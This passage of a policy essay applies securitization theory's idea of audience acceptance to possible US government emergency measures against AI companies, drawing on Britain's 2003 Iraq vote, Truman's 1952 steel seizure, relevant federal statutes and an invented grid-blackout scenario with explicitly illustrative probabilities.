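Later scholars divided the audience into types. In *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* (2010), Léonard and Kaunert identify three: other decision-makers, specialists who want evidence that a policy will work, and the wider world of voters, campaigners and party politics. Their example is a 2003 British proposal to hold asylum seekers in processing centres outside the European Union, which persuaded none of the three. Mark Salter identifies four types (elite, technocratic, scientific and popular), but his example is harder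 to interpret. In 2003 the Pentagon wanted to search huge databases for signs of terrorism through a programme called Total Information Awareness. The defense secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all supported the programme, but the Senate rejected it and it failed.

In INSS's *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, Wertman and Kaunert object that the earlier models cannot explain why one refusal outweighed three acceptances, and that a list of possible audiences can grow without end. They propose two tests. A body is a legal audience if a country's rules require its consent, and a political audience if the people involved believe its consent is needed. The legal test is easy to apply because anyone can read the rules. The political test is harder because it depends on what a leader believes, which is more difficult to observe, and leaders can be wrong about whose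 consent they need.

Many scholars also treat the audience as if it could only say yes or no. Côté (2015), in *Social Securitization Theory*, examined thirty-two empirical studies and found that real audiences help define the threat and choose the policy. The title of a follow-up article, *Agents without agency*, describes the audiences of the original theory. The criticism fits the dispute over Fable 5, because a researcher who recorded only acceptance or refusal would miss that Anthropic rejected the government's demand and then negotiated a different one.

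Floyd would drop the audience from the theory. She has called the audience "a normative concept in analytical disguise", meaning that Wæver thought security policy ought to need consent and so described it as if it did. She is right that governments often act without asking for consent. But without an audience, the theory can't explain why the Senate's refusal mattered. A practical compromise is to take each measure separately and look for whoever could have stopped it by refusing. *‘Securitization’ revisited* calls this group the "enabling audience".

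### Britain's vote for war in 2003

Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, divides Britain's decision to invade Iraq into two stages. In the identification stage, people come to see something as a security problem, and the public's moral support helps. In the mobilization stage, somebody has to authorize the extraordinary means, and Roe considers Parliament's formal support more important than public opinion.

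The polling company MORI measured moral support on March 14–16, 2003, a few days before the war. It asked about 975 British adults whether they would support or oppose British troops joining American-led action in four situations, as Ipsos' *Iraq, The Last Pre-War Polls* records:

| Situation | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find proof of hidden weapons, and the UN Security Council votes for action | 74% | 17% |
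| Proof, but no UN vote | 48% | 37% |
| A UN vote, but no proof | 46% | 41% |
| Neither | 26% | 63% |

Blair had neither, but on March 18 the House of Commons voted 412 to 149 to let the government use "all means necessary" to disarm Iraq, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Iraq — Declaration of War* (2003). The phrase nearly matches Wæver's description of the right that a security claim creates.

The gap between moral and formal support also appeared in Parliament. Just before the main vote, 217 members backed an amendment declaring that the case for war was not yet established, and 396 voted against it (TheyWorkForYou, *Iraq — Case for war not established*, 2003). Only 149 then opposed the war, so at least 68 of the amendment's supporters did not vote against it. Some may have put party loyalty first, or thought it too late to object with troops waiting at the border.

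In Blair's own party, 254 Labour members voted in favour, 84 voted against and 69 were absent. Three of his ministers resigned, including the former foreign secretary Robin Cook (RFE/RL, 2003). The Conservatives, the main opposition party, voted 146 to 2 in favour. If those 146 had voted against the war, Blair would have lost by 295 to 266. The opposition was therefore his enabling audience, and neither the public nor his own party could have replaced it.

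A British prime minister could legally go to war without a vote, under powers inherited from the Crown, which complicates Roe's account. Blair needed Parliament's support because he had promised it a say and might not have stayed in office if he lost the vote. By Wertman and Kaunert's tests, Parliament was a political audience, even though it gave its support through a vote.

### The steel mills in 1952

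The clearest American example of a refused emergency claim comes from the Korean War. In April 1952 the steelworkers' union gave notice of a national strike to begin just after midnight on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government.

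Truman had a good case by the standards of securitization theory. American soldiers were in combat, steel went into nearly all their weapons, and he had inherited ample authority on military matters. His lawyers conceded that no statute covered the seizure. The Defense Production Act then had a clause on taking property, but they called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis, according to the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. They plainly claimed the special right that Wæver described, telling federal judge David Pine that a president has unlimited power in a national crisis and the power to decide what counts as one, as ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* recounts.

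Much of the press was hostile. The New York *Daily News* announced "Truman Does a Hitler", and The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022) recalls that the magazine's own editors wrote of "a flight into pseudo dictatorship". Pine ruled against Truman on April 30, and the Supreme Court did the same on June 2. Justice Hugo Black held that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities", though he did not deny that the country was at war or that it needed steel.

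Congress could therefore have given Truman what he wanted. On June 10 he asked it in person for a seizure law. Truman (1952), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike*, told the members that "the issue of peace or war hangs in the balance". The Senate rejected his proposal 47 to 32 that day. It then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act, an existing labour law under which a court could suspend a strike for up to 80 days. Truman had just told the senators that using the act would be unfair to the workers and might not restore production. The senators treated the strike as a problem but chose a different remedy, which is much how Côté expects audiences to behave.

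The case offers less protection than it seems to. Truman held the mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court stopped him, whereas the Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable lasted less than three weeks. A government that needs a measure only briefly may be finished with it before a court can rule. Truman was also at a disadvantage because Congress had considered giving presidents this kind of power in 1947 and decided against it. Judges defer more to officials who can point to a statute, as the appeals court did when it upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic.

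### American powers and who must agree

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the steel ruling and wrote a separate opinion that lawyers still use to sort such cases. His experience as a legal adviser had taught him that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers" (Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*). A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president is in what he called a "zone of twilight". Power is weakest when the president acts against what Congress has decided (Open Casebook, *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)*).

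The measures that a president might want after an AI crisis fall at different points on this range:

| Measure | Legal basis | Who must consent | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrict one model** | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department | The department itself; a court, on narrow grounds; Congress, by passing a law |
| **Compel production or information** | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president, or an official to whom the president has delegated the power | A court; Congress, by letting the powers lapse |
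| **Use emergency economic powers** | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | The president, who must declare an emergency | A court; Congress, by a resolution that the president can veto |
| **Take over a company** | No general power; a few narrow statutes, or a new law | Congress in most cases, or the owners if they agree to sell | A court; either house of Congress |
| **Fund a state AGI programme** | An appropriation | Both houses of Congress and the president | Either house; the president, by a veto that Congress can override |

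For the top three rows, nobody outside the executive branch has to agree during the crisis, because Congress gave its formal support in 1950, 1977 and 2018. The legislators who voted for those laws had other dangers in mind. Formal support can therefore come decades before the threat, which does not fit the Copenhagen School's sequence of claim, acceptance and measure.

Each of these laws has limits that could matter for AI. The Defense Production Act gives priority to government orders and lets officials demand information about an industry. President Biden used the second power as the basis for the reporting rule in his 2023 executive order. But a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply. If the Pentagon ordered a model without its safeguards, the developer could argue that it sells no such product, and it is unclear who would win.

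The 1977 law applies to threats that come largely from abroad, and it lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It would therefore be easier to use against a Chinese model than one from California. It also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok.

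A takeover would be the hardest measure to defend. The seizure clause that Truman's lawyers found too slow expired in 1953. Some narrower laws survive, including one on factories that refuse military orders, but they were written for wartime production and fit an AI laboratory badly. Congress has not rejected the seizure of AI companies as it rejected the seizure of struck factories, so a president's lawyers could argue that the action fell within Jackson's zone of twilight. Black's opinion for the Court would still count against them because it required the president's authority to come from a statute or the Constitution. The owners would also have a constitutional right to compensation, which would be very expensive for a leading AI company.

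### What polls can predict

Most Americans in the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about AI and thought slower development would be good. That is moral support for doing something, but it doesn't show how many people would accept a ban on a model they use at work, a government-run laboratory or a tax increase to fund the laboratory. Someone who wants slower AI development may well oppose a state programme to build AGI quickly.

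In polls on the Iraq war, support depended heavily on the wording of the question. On the weekend when MORI found 26% support for a war without proof or a UN vote, the polling company ICM found 38% approval for "a military attack on Iraq to remove Saddam Hussein". Ipsos attributes the gap to the difference in questions. ICM's mentioned neither British troops nor the United Nations, so some of its 38% were probably imagining a war that the UN had approved. A question about whether the government should "control dangerous AI" would leave respondents to imagine just as much about what that control involved.

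Opinion also changed once the fighting began. When ICM repeated its question on March 22–23, approval had risen from 38% to 54% in about a week, as The Irish Times' *British poll tracks advancing support for war* reported. Disapproval fell from 44% to 30%. Inspectors had not found the missing proof in the meantime and the Security Council had not voted, but people were now judging a war that their soldiers were fighting.

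An American poll from the same month, PIPA's *Americans on the Iraq War and the Future of the U.N* (2003), found that 75% supported President Bush's decision to go to war, but only 54% said they agreed with it. The other 21% supported the president despite disagreeing with the decision. A government that counted all 75% as convinced would overestimate how long its support might last.

A poll taken before an AI crisis would be a poor guide to what the public would accept during one, because respondents would not know what had happened, which company's model was involved or what the president had already done. In a crisis, people might rally behind the government, as the British and Americans did in 2003, but the effect could be weaker because an order to switch off software puts no soldiers in danger. They might also turn against AI in general. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels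 and Withers fear a backlash like the one after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which they say set back nuclear energy for decades. A better poll would describe one incident, one measure and the measure's drawbacks, then ask the same people again a month later.

### Whether abstract threats meet less resistance

Acceptance may also depend on how directly people know the thing that officials call dangerous. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) predicts that security claims succeed more easily when they concern secret, state-run AI than when they concern commercial products. The argument comes from construal-level theory in psychology, which holds that people picture what is close to them in detail and reduce what is distant to a few essential features. An engineer who works with a commercial model every day knows its failures and limits, and can compare an official's warning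 with experience. Hardly anyone has used a rival's military AI, so few people can check a warning about it in the same way.

Some events of 2026 fit this prediction. The most effective objections to the ban on Fable came from security experts who had been using such models to repair software. Federal agencies that had worked with Claude went back to Anthropic once a judge allowed it.

Other evidence counts against the idea that people are easier to persuade when a threat is abstract. The harshest American measures fell on Claude and Fable, which are commercial products with many users. Congress has not funded the AGI programme that its China commission proposed, although the threat behind it is very abstract. The warning that AI could cause human extinction is more abstract still and has produced mostly voluntary promises. In the MORI poll, concrete proof of hidden weapons raised support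 for war without a UN vote from 26% to 48%.

Max allows for some of this, arguing that security claims about commercial models become more plausible as the models grow more powerful, whatever their users think, and that officials can create distance by classifying information. These additions let the theory accommodate the ban on Fable, but they also make it difficult to refute. Max concludes that researchers still have to test whether the psychological effect appears in decisions about AI.

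Moral support, or agreement in principle that a threat exists, should probably be distinguished from formal support, or consent to a specific measure. People can easily accept an abstract threat in principle, because agreeing requires nothing of them and few know enough to disagree. But a burdensome measure needs consent from legislators, companies and judges, who will ask exactly what happened. Abstraction should therefore help officials win moral support but make formal support harder to get. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same proposed measure with either a vague or a detailed account of the danger.

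### A three-day blackout

Suppose that one winter a group abroad uses an American company's AI model to find flaws in the software that runs a regional electricity grid. The group then cuts power to several million people for three days. Some die from the cold or because their medical equipment stops working. Investigators soon confirm that the attackers used the model, but cannot tell whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

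The president could respond in many ways, of which three are worth comparing: restricting the model, taking over the company, and asking Congress for a state AGI programme. Each needs someone with authority to claim that the attack makes it necessary, then acceptance by the leading people whose judgement others follow, and finally formal authority. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, multiplying the three gives the chance of the measure:

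P(measure) = P(claim) × P(elites accept, given the claim) × P(formal authority, given both)

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. They are not forecasts.

| Measure | Claim | Elites accept | Formal authority | Result | One number changed | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrict the model** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 68% | Elites: 0.80 to 0.40 | 34% |
| **Take over the company** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2% | Formal authority: 0.10 to 0.50 | 10% |
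| **Fund a state AGI programme** | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 6% | Elites: 0.20 to 0.80 | 24% |

Halving any audience's number halves the result, so any audience can lower it substantially by refusing. An audience that already agrees can raise the result only slightly, so persuading the audience with the lowest number in a row would help most.

The elites who would have to accept the restriction are a handful of security officials and the commerce secretary. Formal authority is nearly certain once they agree, because one of them signs the letter. They would have to decide whether the model made a real difference to the attack, and whether switching it off would hurt the engineers using it to repair the grid. If the intelligence agencies concluded that the attackers could have managed with a model that anyone can download, the case for the restriction would be much weaker. The public would hear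 about the decision afterwards.

Congress would decide whether the takeover went ahead. Power would be restored before a committee could hold its first hearing, and members would ask why restricting the model was not enough. The Senate raised a similar objection to Truman during a war. A second attack during the debate might raise the probability of approval from 10% to 50%. Support from opposition leaders, which Blair needed to win the 2003 Iraq vote, might do the same. Even then, the overall probability of a takeover would be only 10%, because advisers might not recommend one and the president might not ask for it.

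The AGI programme has a different weakness, which is that it would have to persuade party leaders and defence officials that it is a sensible answer to a blackout. Supporters would say that only a more capable American system could defend the grid against the next attack, but better software, spare transformers and backup generators would cost less and arrive sooner. If these elites were persuaded, Congress might well follow, since members often like spending that brings jobs to their districts. Certain acceptance by the elites would raise the overall probability from 6% to 24%, while certain acceptance by Congress, currently put at 0.50, would raise it only to 12%.

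There is some evidence for a low figure. In March 2025, about thirty officials, researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to consider how AI might threaten national security. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports that participants wanted to limit the spread of AI systems that could help attackers cause catastrophic harm, and to strengthen defences against cyberattacks. They also recommended that nobody build AGI until a legitimate process had judged its risks tolerable. This suggests that people who have thought about such a crisis beforehand do not necessarily want to speed up AI development in response. However, Washington's China hawks did not attend, and they might have answered differently.

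Preparation could affect acceptance more than persuasion does. Egan and colleagues urge the American government to write plans for several kinds of AI incident so that it can act quickly. In the first hours of a blackout, officials would probably choose a measure that already had a draft order and a legal opinion, and that somebody had accepted months earlier in a meeting few people noticed.

The calculation also assumes that agreement comes before action, but governments do not always work in that order. The commerce secretary could sign the measure first and seek agreement later. The result would then apply more to whether the measure lasts than to whether it is adopted.

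### Acceptance and justification

None of these probabilities shows whether a measure would be right. Floyd treats that as a separate question, and has drawn on the ethics of war to develop a theory of just securitization. In an early version she set three conditions:

1. There is an objective existential threat.
2. The referent object is morally legitimate, so that a regime that depends on abusing people could not justify emergency measures to save itself.
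3. The response is appropriate to the threat, and the actor sincerely means to deal with that threat.

She later added requirements, including that the measures should do less harm than they prevent and be more likely to succeed than the alternatives.

The invasion of Iraq had formal support in Britain and, by late March, majority approval. But inspectors never found the stockpiles of weapons that the government had warned of, so the invasion fails the first condition. Blair's sincerity would not change this, because a leader can sincerely believe in a threat that does not exist.

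The steel seizure is a less clear case. Truman's lawyers had told the courts that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation, but eight days into the strike Truman told Congress that the companies and the union had offered to keep making steel for the troops, and that "we should be able to meet our most critical military needs". He still worried about equipment for allies, new defence plants and the wider economy. But a milder arrangement could apparently cover the most urgent danger, which is a reason to doubt that seizing the whole industry was appropriate.

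In the invented blackout, people who need heat and hospitals are a legitimate referent object. A three-day regional power cut can threaten lives but not the country's survival, though repeated attacks on several regions could do much worse. Restricting the model would be easiest to justify if tests showed that it gave attackers a large advantage and that no weaker measure, such as blocking certain requests, would remove that advantage. Taking over the company would need evidence that its managers could not or would not fix the problem. The AGI programme might be good policy for other reasons, but for years it would do nothing about the flaws the attackers had used.

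Floyd's conditions depend on facts that officials may keep secret. An audience shown only a summary of classified evidence can consent, but it can't judge whether the threat is real or the response fits. Independent testing before a crisis would therefore help with justification as well as acceptance, since someone outside the government would already know roughly what the model could do.

### Signs of acceptance

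During a real crisis, observers would have to judge acceptance from what people did. The most useful signs are actions that cost something:

| Audience | Acceptance is forming | Acceptance is failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials** | Agencies that did not ask for the measure spend their own money on it. | Ministers resign, or agencies seek exemptions and go back to the restricted product. |
| **Legislators** | Opposition leaders vote for the measure, or argue only about its details. | Members ask for the evidence, or vote for something milder. |
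| **Judges** | They examine the evidence and still let the measure stand. | Government lawyers abandon factual claims when a judge asks for proof. |
| **Companies and experts** | Testers with access to the model confirm the danger, and rival developers adopt the same safeguards without an order. | Companies obey but sue, and experts publicly dispute the evidence. |
| **The public** | Support lasts after the emergency and survives questions that mention its costs. | Support drops when the question mentions costs or missing proof. |

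Silence is harder to interpret. In April 1952, Truman told Congress that he would keep control of the steel mills unless it acted. For two months it did nothing, and he kept them. But the justices did not treat that silence as permission, and the Senate's vote in June showed that it had not meant agreement. Obedience can also be mistaken for acceptance. The steel companies followed Sawyer's orders from the first day, but under protest, while their lawyers prepared the case that ended the seizure.
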